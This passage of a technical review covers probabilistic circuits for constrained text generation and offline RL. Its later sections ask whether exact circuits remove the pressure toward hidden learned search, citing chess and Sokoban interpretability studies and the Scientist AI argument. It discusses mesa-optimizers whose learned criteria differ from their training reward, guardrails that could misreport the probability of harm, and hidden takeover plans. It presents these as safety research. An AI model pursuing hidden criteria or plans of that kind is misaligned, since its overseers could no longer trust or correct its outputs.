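The mixture helped clearly on the copying patterns, a little on UD-ATIS and not at all on Penn Treebank. Zhao and colleagues conclude that mixtures are more expressive in theory, but current training methods can't yet exploit this on real text.

The mixture's loss of 5.431 on the copying patterns is hard to interpret, because an equal mixture of the two circuits that scored 3.158 and 3.144 should have a loss of about 3.2. Such a mixture assigns every sequence at least half the probability that the better circuit does, which raises the loss by at most 0.69 nats per sequence, or about 0.02 per token. The components or the scoring must therefore have differed between the experiments. Smaller circuits could explain the higher loss, since a circuit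 with 8 states can pass on at most 2.1 of the 6.2 nats in each copied token.

These patterns also don't meet the condition in Theorem 2. A single tree that groups positions 1, 2, 17 and 18, then 3, 4, 19 and 20, and so on, can represent both patterns. It needs $512^2$, or 262,144, states, while a matched tree needs 512. The mixture therefore needs far fewer states in practice, but the ratio doesn't grow with sequence length.

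On real text, the circuits were probably too small for a fair test of routing. The Penn Treebank circuits had 8 states per node and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. Even a mixture of all nine trees has only 72 distributions to average at each position, so at most 72 tokens could ever get more than 50% probability there. Better routing may not help much when the output is this limited. The UD-ATIS models trained for only three epochs, and the best single tree's loss equals that of a uniform choice among about 1,070 of the vocabulary's 2,000 tokens.

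Larger circuits might not settle the matter either. A better tree would let a circuit represent more dependence between variables, but training might leave much of that capacity unused, as it did in the image circuits of *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*.

For some distributions, no mixture of trees is enough. *Continuous Noisy-Loop Models* (Le, 2026) also studies a square grid in which each point has a hidden value of +1 or −1, and a noisy sensor on each edge reports whether the two ends agree. Around any small square, the number of edges whose ends disagree is always even. Any three of the square's sensors are therefore independent, but together they help predict the fourth. With $d$ sensors, an algorithm based on determinants answers marginal queries in about $d^{1.5}$ steps.

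Le proves that a decomposable circuit with non-negative weights needs $\exp(\Theta(\sqrt{d}))$ nodes to approximate such a distribution to within any fixed total variation distance below 1, even if different parts of the circuit follow different trees. The proof assumes that no single leaf covers more than a fixed fraction of the sensors. The circuit must be this large because any roughly even division of the sensors cuts through on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ separate squares, and a product node loses the dependence within each of them. The earlier bounds at a fixed level of error covered only deterministic circuits. Le's bound doesn't cover circuits with negative weights.

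## Circuits in use for text generation and decision-making

Circuits predict text less accurately than transformers, but they can compute probabilities about unfinished text that a transformer can't compute efficiently. Several systems therefore combine the two. In most of them, the neural network remains the main store of knowledge, and a smaller circuit approximates it for the queries it can't handle. The circuit's results are exact only for its own distribution, which differs from the network's, and the systems vary in how much harm that mismatch can do.

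### How an HMM steers a language model

Suppose a language model has written "The grass is wet", and a user wants the word "rain" to appear before the text ends. Writing $\alpha$ for this constraint, Bayes' rule gives the correct distribution for the next token, $v$, after the text so far, $x_{\le t}$:

$$P_{\text{LM}}(v \mid x_{\le t}, \alpha) \propto P_{\text{LM}}(v \mid x_{\le t})\; P_{\text{LM}}(\alpha \mid x_{\le t}, v)$$

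The first factor is the model's ordinary prediction. The second is the probability that the finished text will meet the constraint, and computing it requires a sum over every possible continuation. With 32 tokens left and a vocabulary of 50,257, there are about $10^{150}$ continuations.

Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, took the second factor from an HMM instead. Their system, GeLaTo, has four steps:

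1. Draw many texts from the language model without any constraint.
2. Train an HMM on those texts. Making them as probable as possible also minimizes the KL divergence from the language model to the HMM.
3. For each possible next token, use the HMM to compute the probability that the finished text will meet the constraint.
4. Multiply this by the language model's probability for the token, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

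The first two steps happen only once, whatever constraints users later choose. Here is step 4 with invented numbers, where the full stop would end the text:

| Next token | Language model | HMM's chance of "rain" | Product | Rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| . | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| from | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| and | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.06 |

For step 3, let $g_t(z)$ be the probability that "rain" appears after position $t$, given hidden state $z$ at that position. At the last position $n$, $g_n(z) = 0$. Earlier values follow by working backwards:

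$$g_t(z) = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z)\Big[P(\text{rain} \mid z') + \big(1 - P(\text{rain} \mid z')\big)\, g_{t+1}(z')\Big]$$

The next state either produces "rain" or produces another token, in which case the word still has to appear later. These values don't depend on the text, so the system can compute them before it starts writing. During writing, the forward algorithm keeps track of the probable hidden states. If "rain" hasn't appeared yet, its chance of appearing later is

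$$P_{\text{HMM}}(\alpha \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_z P(z \mid x_{\le t})\, g_t(z)$$

### From keywords to general rules

GeLaTo could only require keywords. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung et al., 2024) extends the method to any rule that a deterministic finite automaton can check. Such an automaton reads a text one token at a time and moves between a fixed set of states, such as "no 'rain' yet" and "'rain' has appeared". Its system, Ctrl-G, runs the backward calculation over every pair of an HMM state and an automaton state, which amounts to multiplying the HMM by a circuit for the rule. For $n$ tokens, $h$ hidden states and an automaton with $m$ edges, this takes on the order of $nmh^2$ steps, so it is practical only if the rule has a reasonably small automaton.

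Both systems were tested on CommonGen, a benchmark that gives a model three to five words, such as "car", "snow" and "drive", and asks for a sentence that uses them all in any inflected form. BLEU-4 scores the overlap with human-written sentences, from 0 to 100. All the methods below steered GPT2-large, a language model from 2019:

| Method | Source of guidance | BLEU-4 | All words used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
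| FUDGE | neural classifier | 24.6 | 47.0% |
| A*esque | heuristic search | 28.2 | 98.8% |
| GeLaTo | HMM, 4,096 states | 29.0 | 100% |
| Ctrl-G | HMM, 32,768 states | 31.5 | 100% |

FUDGE trains a network to approximate the same probability that the HMM computes exactly for its own distribution. It did worse here, even though its language model and A*esque's had been trained on examples with keywords and those used by GeLaTo and Ctrl-G had not.

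The guidance can slow generation considerably. With a fine-tuned language model and five required words, GeLaTo took 128 seconds per sentence at its widest search setting, compared with 34 seconds for the language model alone. Ctrl-G's extra time per token grows roughly in proportion to the size of the automaton but doesn't depend on the length of the text.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Ctrl-G on story editing, using TULU2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained an HMM with about 2 billion parameters on 5 million of its samples. The systems had to continue a story or fill a gap in one, often with required phrases, a required length or both. Annotators rated the writing from 1 to 5 without knowing the constraints:

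| Task | System | Quality | Constraints met | Constraints met and quality above 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuation | GPT-4 | 4.40 | 57% | 56% |
| Continuation | Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 100% | 92% |
| Insertion | GPT-4 | 3.44 | 36% | 24% |
| Insertion | Ctrl-G | 3.67 | 100% | 79% |

For insertion, Ctrl-G's language model receives only the text before the gap. The text after the gap is part of the constraint, so the HMM alone guides the new passage towards it. Conditioning on later words helps most here. Current models are far ahead of GPT-4 and may follow such instructions more reliably, but a prompt still doesn't guarantee that they will.

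A smaller experiment used 293 grade-school maths problems where TULU2 had left some of the given numbers out of its reasoning. Using Ctrl-G to promote those numbers raised accuracy from 24.9% to 28.3%. The language model still has to do the maths, since the HMM can only help the numbers appear in the text.

### What a poor HMM can spoil

Even an inaccurate HMM preserves the guarantee, as long as it gives every valid continuation some probability. Its probability of meeting the constraint is then zero exactly when no valid completion exists, so the system never chooses a token that makes the constraint impossible to meet.

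The other probabilities affect which valid texts the system writes. If the language model's chance of reaching "rain" after "from" were 0.4 instead of the HMM's 0.2, the correct probability for "from" would be 0.97 rather than 0.94. Larger errors can make the writing awkward. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a sentence ending with "in the park", a tool that only blocked impossible tokens attached the phrase to unrelated text about a suspect. Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

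In the GeLaTo experiments, BLEU scores rose during training as the HMM fit the language model better. The two limits described in earlier sections therefore matter here. An HMM can only average fixed token distributions, and adding hidden states brings diminishing returns.

One remedy, from *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025), is to set the HMM's starting state using the language model's representation of the text so far. This scored 32.1 on CommonGen, compared with 29.0 for a standard HMM, though Ctrl-G had already reached 31.5 with a larger HMM. The HMM still sums exactly over continuations, but it can no longer sum out a missing word in the earlier text, because the language model now reads that text.

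### Steering towards softer goals

No small automaton can check whether a text is toxic. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, use a classifier that gives each token a weight $w(x)$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights to score the whole text. A product of separate weights fits into the backward calculation:

$$g_t(z) = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z)\, g_{t+1}(z') \sum_x P(x \mid z')\, w(x)$$

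Here $g_n(z) = 1$, and $g_t(z)$ is the expected score of the rest of the text. A neural classifier's score doesn't generally split up this way, so computing the exact sum would be impractical.

In tests of TRACE, language models generated 25 continuations for each prompt, and the toxicity rate was the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. For GPT2-large, TRACE reduced this rate from 25.4% to 2.6%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes the model on pairs of better and worse responses, also reached 2.6% but made the wording less varied. For the newer Gemma-2B, the rate fell from 23% to 2% with TRACE and 6% with DPO. TRACE took about 1.1 times as long as ordinary generation.

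A new goal needs only a new set of token weights, which takes about ten seconds to fit. Weng and colleagues also made the models imitate 76 characters, including Abraham Lincoln and Thor, with about three seconds of training per character.

TRACE doesn't guarantee that a text will be non-toxic, however accurate its HMM is. Its classifier scores words separately, so it can miss a threat made of individually harmless words. Weng and colleagues confirmed that the classifier matched toxicity scores less well than neural classifiers did. HMM quality also made a small difference. With Gemma-2B, 3% of prompts had a toxic continuation when the HMM was trained on 1 million samples, and 2% when it was trained on 10 million.

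### Letting the language model correct the HMM

Commercial and open-source tools for structured output usually block only the tokens that immediately break a rule. In the grass example, they would block the full stop and rescale the probabilities of "from" and "and" to 0.6 and 0.4, even though "and" rarely leads to "rain". They can also let a model reach the length limit before it finishes a valid output, for example if it keeps opening braces in JSON.

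Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) improve on this in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*. They use only the automaton to block every token that leaves no valid completion within the length limit. They can also add an HMM to favour tokens that are likely to lead to a valid completion.

A resampling method called sequential Monte Carlo then corrects the remaining bias. The system writes several texts in parallel. After each token, a text gains weight if the language model assigned that token more probability than the guided system did, and loses weight if it assigned less. The system then resamples the texts in proportion to their weights. As the number of texts grows, the results converge to the language model's own distribution given the constraint, despite the HMM's errors.

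They tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on writing function calls in JSON and database queries in SQL:

| Method | Slowdown | Valid JSON, 16 texts | Correct SQL, 1 text | Correct SQL, 8 texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary blocking | 1.08× | 95.4% | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| Blocking with length limit | 1.10× | 100% | 59.0% | 69.0% |
| Length limit and HMM | 3.1–10.2× | 100% | 56.2% | 69.1% |

The slowdowns are for function calls and depend on the size of the HMM. The automaton alone provides the guarantee. With eight texts, the HMM adds only 0.1 points to SQL accuracy, and with one text, which resampling can't correct, it lowers accuracy. It is more useful for function calls, where it takes fewer texts to approach the accuracy of exact sampling.

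Dang and colleagues also support nondeterministic automata, which can follow several paths for the same text. For character-level SQL rules, a nondeterministic automaton needed about 8,000 states, compared with about 57,000 for a deterministic one. For token-level rules, the computer ran out of memory while building the deterministic automaton. But multiplying an HMM by a nondeterministic automaton counts a text once for every accepting path, just as the "rain or sprinkler" formula counted one case twice. The result is no longer the HMM's exact conditional probability, and resampling has to correct for this too.

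### Predicting several tokens together

Circuits can also speed up generation. Language models that work one byte at a time need many steps. Predicting several bytes together saves steps, but the usual shortcut treats the bytes as independent. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (Grivas, Loconte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for a capital of South Africa. If "Cape Town" and "Pretoria" are equally likely, independent choices can produce "Cretoria". The first eight bytes of the two names differ at every position, so independent choices would match one of the names only 2 times in 256. A sum node over two products, one for each name, would match every time.

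In one system, a circuit drafts up to 16 bytes at a time, using weights that the language model sets afresh for each context. The language model then checks the whole draft in parallel and rejects bytes that don't fit its own predictions. This technique, called speculative decoding, preserves the language model's output distribution, so a bad draft only slows generation.

The method made EvaByte, a byte-level model, 5.15 times as fast as when it wrote one byte at a time. For a byte-level version of Llama 3.2 3B, the figure was 2.24. Most of the gain came from drafting several bytes at once. Drafting with circuits was 1.17 times as fast as drafting that treated the bytes as independent.

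Diffusion language models, which fill in many blanks in parallel, have a similar problem. If a model fills the two blanks after "He is from" independently, it can combine "San Diego" and "New York" into "San York". In the hybrid model of *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models*, introduced in the previous section, the circuit makes the choice for each blank depend on the other. Training the circuit took about three GPU hours. When the model had only 64 steps to write its answer, the circuit raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 34.0% to 56.4%. Unlike in speculative decoding, no second model checks the tokens, so the circuit's errors can reach the output.

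### Choosing actions from recorded experience

Offline reinforcement learning trains a system on a fixed record of states, actions and rewards, without letting it try new actions. One approach fits a transformer to the record and then asks it for actions that lead to a high return, meaning total future reward. (Conditioning on a goal in this way also turns a predictor into something that acts, which matters for safety.)

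Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Tractable Inference Perspective of Offline RL*, found that offline RL models can estimate how good an action is but often fail to choose the good ones. The returns estimated by one model, Trajectory Transformer, closely tracked the returns it achieved. But when its chosen actions were ranked by estimated return within each state, they averaged only about 0.7 in most tests, where 1 is the highest possible rank.

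Trajectory Transformer samples actions and keeps those with high estimated returns. This works poorly when good actions are rare and each action has many parts, such as a torque for every joint of a robot. Decision Transformer conditions directly on a high return, which can favor actions that did well by luck. Suppose action A returns 100 one time in ten and otherwise 0, while action B always returns 50. Conditioning on a return of 100 selects A, although B's average return is five times as high.

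Liu and colleagues' system, Trifle, adds a circuit and chooses the parts of an action one at a time:

$$\tilde{p}(a_i \mid s, a_{<i}) \propto p_{\text{transformer}}(a_i \mid s, a_{<i})\; p_{\text{circuit}}(V \ge v \mid s, a_{\le i})$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a_i$ is part $i$ of the action, $V$ is the return and $v$ is a target. This is the same reweighting as in GeLaTo, with a high return in place of a required word. The circuit sums out the parts not yet chosen, so it can assess an incomplete action.

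Liu and colleagues prove that conditioning on a high *expected* return is NP-hard, even for a circuit with exact marginals and only one sum node. Trifle therefore uses the formula to propose candidates, discards those with low expected returns, and searches over sequences of the rest.

Trifle raised Trajectory Transformer's average score from 78.9 to 83.1 across nine datasets from simulated walking and running robots. On this scale, random actions score 0 and a well-trained agent scores 100. The best competing method, a diffusion model, averaged 81.8.

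The circuit can also condition on safety limits. When Liu and colleagues capped the torque at the foot joints, Trifle scored 81.9, 109.6 and 105.1 on three robots, compared with 77.8, 100.0 and 103.6 for Trajectory Transformer. The difference on the third robot is smaller than the variation between runs.

### A circuit that predicts what happens next

The walking tasks mainly test whether a circuit can improve the choice of actions. A noisy taxi game tests a circuit as a dynamics model, which predicts the consequences of actions. The taxi must pick up a passenger on a small grid and drive them to a destination. Each move has a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction, so five moves in a row go as planned only 17% of the time.

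Trajectory Transformer has to estimate a plan's value by sampling possible routes. Trifle's circuit sums out the states along the way. Expected values add, so the expected return of a plan from time $t$ to $t'$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V] = \sum_{\tau=t}^{t'-1} \mathbb{E}[r_\tau \mid s_t, a_{t:t'}] + \mathbb{E}[R_{t'} \mid s_t, a_{t:t'}]$$

where $r_\tau$ is the reward at one step and $R_{t'}$ is the return after the plan ends. Each term needs the distribution of only one variable, which the circuit computes exactly.

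The training data contained 1,000 successful but inefficient trips, with an average return of −128. In 1,000 test trials, Trifle achieved higher returns than both transformers and Dichotomy of Control, a method designed for random environments. Its predictions also tracked the true returns more closely than Trajectory Transformer's. In FrozenLake, another game with slippery movement, the transformers' performance fell quickly as the training data got worse, while Trifle's fell much less.

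This is good evidence that exact sums help when outcomes are random, but only in small simulated worlds. Trifle also approximates the probability that a plan's return exceeds a target by treating the rewards at different steps as independent, which adds error when movement is random. Liu and colleagues note that an inaccurate circuit would make Trifle's decisions worse, and that circuit software could slow it down.

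### Relying on the stand-in's answer

In several of the text systems, another component limits the effect of the circuit's errors. The automaton enforces the rule, resampling corrects the bias, or the language model checks the draft. A guardrail that used a stand-in circuit to estimate the probability of harm would need a similar correction, because an error in that estimate could directly allow a harmful action.

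If the language model is the world model, any difference between its exact answer and the HMM's is inference error, even though the HMM computes its own answer exactly. Weng and colleagues describe TRACE as making the main approximation once, when the HMM is trained, instead of at every query.

Rare events are a particular problem because the HMM learns from a limited number of samples. Suppose that one in ten million of the language model's texts describes a certain kind of accident. Five million samples, the number used for Ctrl-G's story editor, would contain no such text about 61% of the time. In that case, the HMM would still give the accident some probability, but only by generalizing from other texts. Drawing extra samples about the relevant situations would help if the designers knew which ones to look for.

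A circuit that served as the world model itself would avoid this problem, but it would have to hold the knowledge that these systems leave to the neural network.

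## Does an exact model remove the pressure toward hidden search?

If a circuit is itself the world model, nobody has to train an inference network, which removes one reason for a hidden search to develop. The benefit depends on how strong the pressure toward hidden search was, and the best evidence on that comes from neural networks that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban. Training still rewards the circuit for reducing model error.

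### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for circuits, assembled here from their mathematical properties and the general worry about learned search, has three premises:

1. Engineers train an inference network to reduce inference error. This training rewards any internal procedure that reduces it, including a search that nobody designed.
2. A smooth and decomposable circuit answers every marginal and conditional query exactly, so there is no inference error left for training to reduce.
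3. The procedure that produces the answers is the ordinary pass, which people designed and proved correct. It performs the same additions and multiplications whatever the evidence, and only the values at the leaves change.

If all three hold, answering these queries creates no pressure toward hidden search. This conclusion doesn't extend to queries the circuit can't answer exactly, such as most MAP queries on a circuit that isn't deterministic.

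The third premise doesn't by itself rule out hidden search. A neural network of fixed depth also performs the same sequence of operations for every input, and it can still learn a search. The important difference is that each node in a circuit outputs a known quantity, the probability of the evidence within its scope under that node's distribution, whereas training determines what the intermediate numbers in a neural network represent.

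Exact answers are also consistent with each other. In the two-component garden circuit, the probability of wet grass is 0.38 and the probability of rain and wet grass together is 0.23. A network that answered these queries separately might return 0.20 for wet grass and 0.23 for rain and wet grass together, which is impossible. A circuit can't make this mistake because it computes both answers from one distribution. For the same reason, it can't return a low probability of harm for one query while its answers to other queries imply a high one.

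Auditors can catch some of a network's inference errors by comparing its answers to related questions, but a circuit's answers are always consistent, so it would pass every such test even if its distribution were badly wrong. The 2026 safety argument for Scientist AI would also need some reworking before it applied to circuits. Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous predictors to be rare because they would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, but in a circuit, one set of wrong weights changes all the related answers together.

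### Look-ahead in a chess network

The second and third premises follow from the mathematics of circuits, but the first is an empirical claim. If that claim is true, networks trained to reproduce a long computation in one pass should sometimes learn something like search.

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network, which suggests promising moves, with a tree search, which explores what might follow. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it plays at a Lichess rating above 2600 with a single pass per position. Its developers trained it to match the results of tree searches that used an earlier network. This is much like training an inference network, which also has to produce in one pass an answer that would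 otherwise take far more computation.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move. They kept the 22,500 or so that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. Solving them usually depends on a good follow-up after the opponent's reply, so the researchers looked for signs that the network represents this follow-up, the third move in the sequence. The network keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, which made several tests possible:

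- They replaced the values on one square with values from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move would land was enough, on average, to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's destination, the most important other square would lower it only to about 37%.
- They set to zero a single number that controls how much information passes from the third move's square to the first move's square. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers. In more than 10% of puzzles, removing this one would take the correct move from 50% to 18% or lower.
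- They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the third move from the network's internal values. It was right 92% of the time about where the piece would land, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead, at least in difficult tactical positions. But Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle. They reserve "search" for comparing several lines, which they didn't test for.

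In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied 609 puzzles with alternative lines. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh, although the seventh was only weakly detectable.

A newer Leela network seems to evaluate candidate moves side by side. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into small interpretable units called features and found the 100 that most influenced each of its top two moves. On average, only 7% of the combined features appeared in both sets, and fewer than 2% did when the network clearly preferred one move. Part of this separation may come from the network's design, which scores each move using only its start and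 end squares. Separate evaluation also doesn't show that the network generates new candidates during its computation, as a full search would.

These results support the first premise, but chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do. The training targets also came from a search, so look-ahead was a natural way to match them. The targets for an inference network are sums over possible explanations, and it is less clear that picking out a few good candidates is the easiest way to approximate such a sum.

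### Solutions that the network finds and discards

A learned search doesn't necessarily decide the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would output if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favored the winning move but the final output was a different move. Almost half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

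The look-ahead still worked in these positions. Probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. The network failed because its last layers increasingly favour safe play. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and in 68% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal values so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

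They also checked whether the training objective was to blame by running the kind of search that generates Leela's training targets. On average, the search put 93% of its weight on the winning move, so the objective would have rewarded that move if these positions had come up in training. The most likely explanation is that a preference for safety works well in ordinary positions and carries over to rare ones where it fails. The same structure appears in Hubinger and colleagues' example of a system that learns to head for red things instead of doors.

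A guardrail's network could likewise identify a route to harm in its middle layers but report a low probability because such routes were rare in training. Comparing the network's outputs might reveal this failure. Leela's network has a second output that predicts the result of the game, and in 97% of these puzzles it rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

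### A planner inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid of walls until all of them are on target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a recurrent network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner. Such a network applies the same layers repeatedly and carries information from one step to the next.

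They found its plans stored in a readable form. Particular parts of the network's memory, which they call path channels, record the direction in which a box or the player will later move from each square. The network builds a plan in stages:

1. It marks the first few squares of possible paths next to the boxes and targets.
2. It extends these paths, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
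3. If a path runs into an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route develop.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Erasing the stored values in the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 58%, while erasing them in the other 37 channels cut it by 11%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other independently trained networks.

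Giving a recurrent network that plays Sokoban more time to compute, by showing it the opening position ten times before it moves, raises its solve rate by 4.7%. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) connects such gains to the network's tendency to pace around before acting, which gives its plan time to improve.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a kind of learned optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues had described without an example. The network's learned criterion also differs from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the values in the path channels don't reflect a plan's length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because shorter routes connect to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban,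 but it shows that a learned search can use a criterion that its designers didn't choose.

The Sokoban network is the clearest example of hidden search, but its training was less like an inference network's than Leela's was. It received rewards based on the effects of its actions, and Bengio and colleagues rule out such rewards for their Predictor. Leela's network learned to look ahead from fixed records of earlier searches, so ruling out these rewards may not be enough to prevent look-ahead.

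### Thinner evidence from language models

An inference network for a general world model would probably resemble a language model more than a game-playing network, and the evidence for hidden search in language models is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that found limited planning. The model represented a goal in advance and used it to shape the words leading up to it, all within a single line.

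*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports contrary evidence from a language model trained by reinforcement learning on a small board game. The model wrote out conditional plans and chose optimal moves, but its descriptions of the board were often false. It once wrote that only one square was empty when there were six. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model relied on features of the prompt instead of an internal search.

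A transformer's fixed depth limits how far it can look ahead in one pass, but the limit may be high. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer with $k$ layers that can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead in a graph, and proves that training on suitably chosen worked examples can find it. That is 9 steps with 6 layers and 513 with 12. The result covers an idealized mathematical task, so it shows only that depth alone doesn't rule out substantial search.

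### Scarce computation and hidden plans

In the 2025 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues see limited computation as partly reassuring because it affects which theories the system favours. To weigh a theory, the system uses its inference network to estimate how probable the theory makes the observed data. If a theory takes a lot of computation to use, the network will tend to miss the cases that the theory predicts well, so the theory's weight falls. For example, the equations of quantum physics are impractical for large molecules, so a system with limited computation would come to rely on the approximations of chemistry instead, and on those of biology at larger scales.

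Bengio and colleagues apply similar reasoning to hidden plans. A theory that also encoded an agent's goals would need a longer description, and ten extra bits would divide its prior probability by 1,024. Working out a long-term plan would also take computation away from a network that already has too little, so its predictions would get worse elsewhere. They say this threat needs more research, but they think the two penalties together make it unlikely.

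This is a good reason to doubt that a network would devote much computation to a takeover plan that doesn't improve its predictions, but a much weaker argument against a search that does. If generating and comparing a few explanations is the way to reduce inference error with the least computation, then a shortage of computation makes training more likely to favor that search. Leela's network also has limited capacity, and training devoted some of it to look-ahead because look-ahead helped.

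Scarcity also does little to prevent a search from using a bad criterion. A bias toward safe moves may take no more computation than an accurate judgement, and possibly less, and it probably improves the network's score on ordinary positions. The penalties Bengio and colleagues describe would therefore mainly discourage elaborate plans, and would hardly affect a crude rule that ranks explanations well most of the time.

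A circuit turns the preference for theories that need little compute into a strict requirement. Any distribution it represents takes little compute to query relative to the circuit's size, and theories that would need too large a circuit can't be used. A circuit might represent something like the approximations of chemistry, but it couldn't store the short quantum equations and work out their consequences when queried, so the limit on compute leads to model error.

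### What a sum-product pass can encode

Training still rewards lower model error, so a circuit might learn to reproduce the effects of planning. This would be useful whenever the data record the behaviour of people or programs that plan.

The forward algorithm shows that a circuit can do this to some extent. Suppose the hidden states of an HMM are 100 rooms in a building, and its transitions describe how a person wanders between them. The person starts in a hallway and is equally likely to go left or right. We learn that they were at the exit 20 steps later. If 1% of the walks that begin on the left end at the exit at that time, and 4% of those that begin on the right do, the probability that they went right is

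$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.04}{0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.04} = 0.8$$

There could be as many as $10^{40}$ routes, and the pass accounts for all of them using about 200,000 edges. Its result for the first step depends on where each choice leads, so in that sense the circuit looks ahead.

The forward algorithm adds up every route and weights each one only by its probability under the model, whereas the hidden search in the original worry generates a few candidates and chooses among them by a learned standard. The modeller also knows where the calculation happens and what every intermediate number means.

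If all the weights are non-negative, the arithmetic also prevents an increase in one node's output from decreasing another's. Evidence can reduce a branch to zero through the branch's own leaves, but one branch can't suppress another the way competing plans suppress each other in the Sokoban network. Circuits with negative weights don't have this restriction because they can subtract.

Size is probably the more important limit. Whatever the pass carries from one part of the evidence to another has to fit into the hidden states. A circuit can easily give each of 100 rooms its own state, but chess has far too many positions for that. A circuit trained on chess games would have to group huge numbers of positions together, and its predictions would suffer. So the limit that makes circuits worse than transformers at predicting text also restricts how much planning they can imitate.

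A large trained circuit could still contain something like a search. Training determines what the hidden states represent, and some of them could stand for plans that people in the data were following. To find out, someone would have to work out what the states mean.

### Whether circuits are easier to read

Researchers can fix one of a circuit's hidden states and compute the exact distribution of any visible variable, or fix the evidence and compute the probability of each hidden state. With neural networks, they often have to train probes, which can be misleading. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes for the Sokoban network had partly relied on channels that were only correlated with the plan. Editing what those probes had identified succeeded in changing the player's next move 21% of the time, compared with 53% for editing the path channels themselves.

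But we can know a state's distribution without knowing what the state corresponds to in the world. Alignment researchers have debated whether probabilistic models in general are any easier to understand than neural networks. One side argued that if engineers train each part for its own job, its role should be clearer than that of a part in a system trained as a whole. They also argued that a system that does most of its work through separate inference and planning can have a smaller world model with simpler concepts. The other side accepted both advantages but thought that either kind of model had the same central problem of matching its internal parts to things in the world. The two sides ended up largely agreeing that a learned probabilistic model would differ from a neural network only in degree, and that it wasn't clear the difference would be large. Refusing to learn the model from data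 would avoid the matching problem but seriously reduce the system's capability.

Circuits get less from the second advantage than other probabilistic models do. The rules for a 30-by-30 grid of garden plots are short, but by the standard compilation estimate, the circuit for them would have about 1.9 trillion edges. The circuit has to be large because its structure encodes the computation that a separate inference algorithm would otherwise perform. Learned circuits are also too big for a person to read. The largest text model described earlier has 524,288 hidden states, and nobody assigned them meanings.

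Neural networks have also been difficult to explain completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, and now favours work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. This is urgent partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

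Some researchers are more optimistic about neural networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that most individual neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an older image network were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. If the hypothesis is right, neural networks may lose much of their disadvantage, though researchers would still need to understand how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer.

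Sandmann and colleagues had to reconstruct a chess network's preferences layer by layer to discover that it had found a checkmate and discarded it. In a circuit, no learned step comes between the distribution and the answer, so investigators would already know that a low probability of harm came from the distribution itself. They would still have to explain why training produced that distribution, which could be just as hard with half a million unnamed states.

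## Where search can reappear in a system built on circuits

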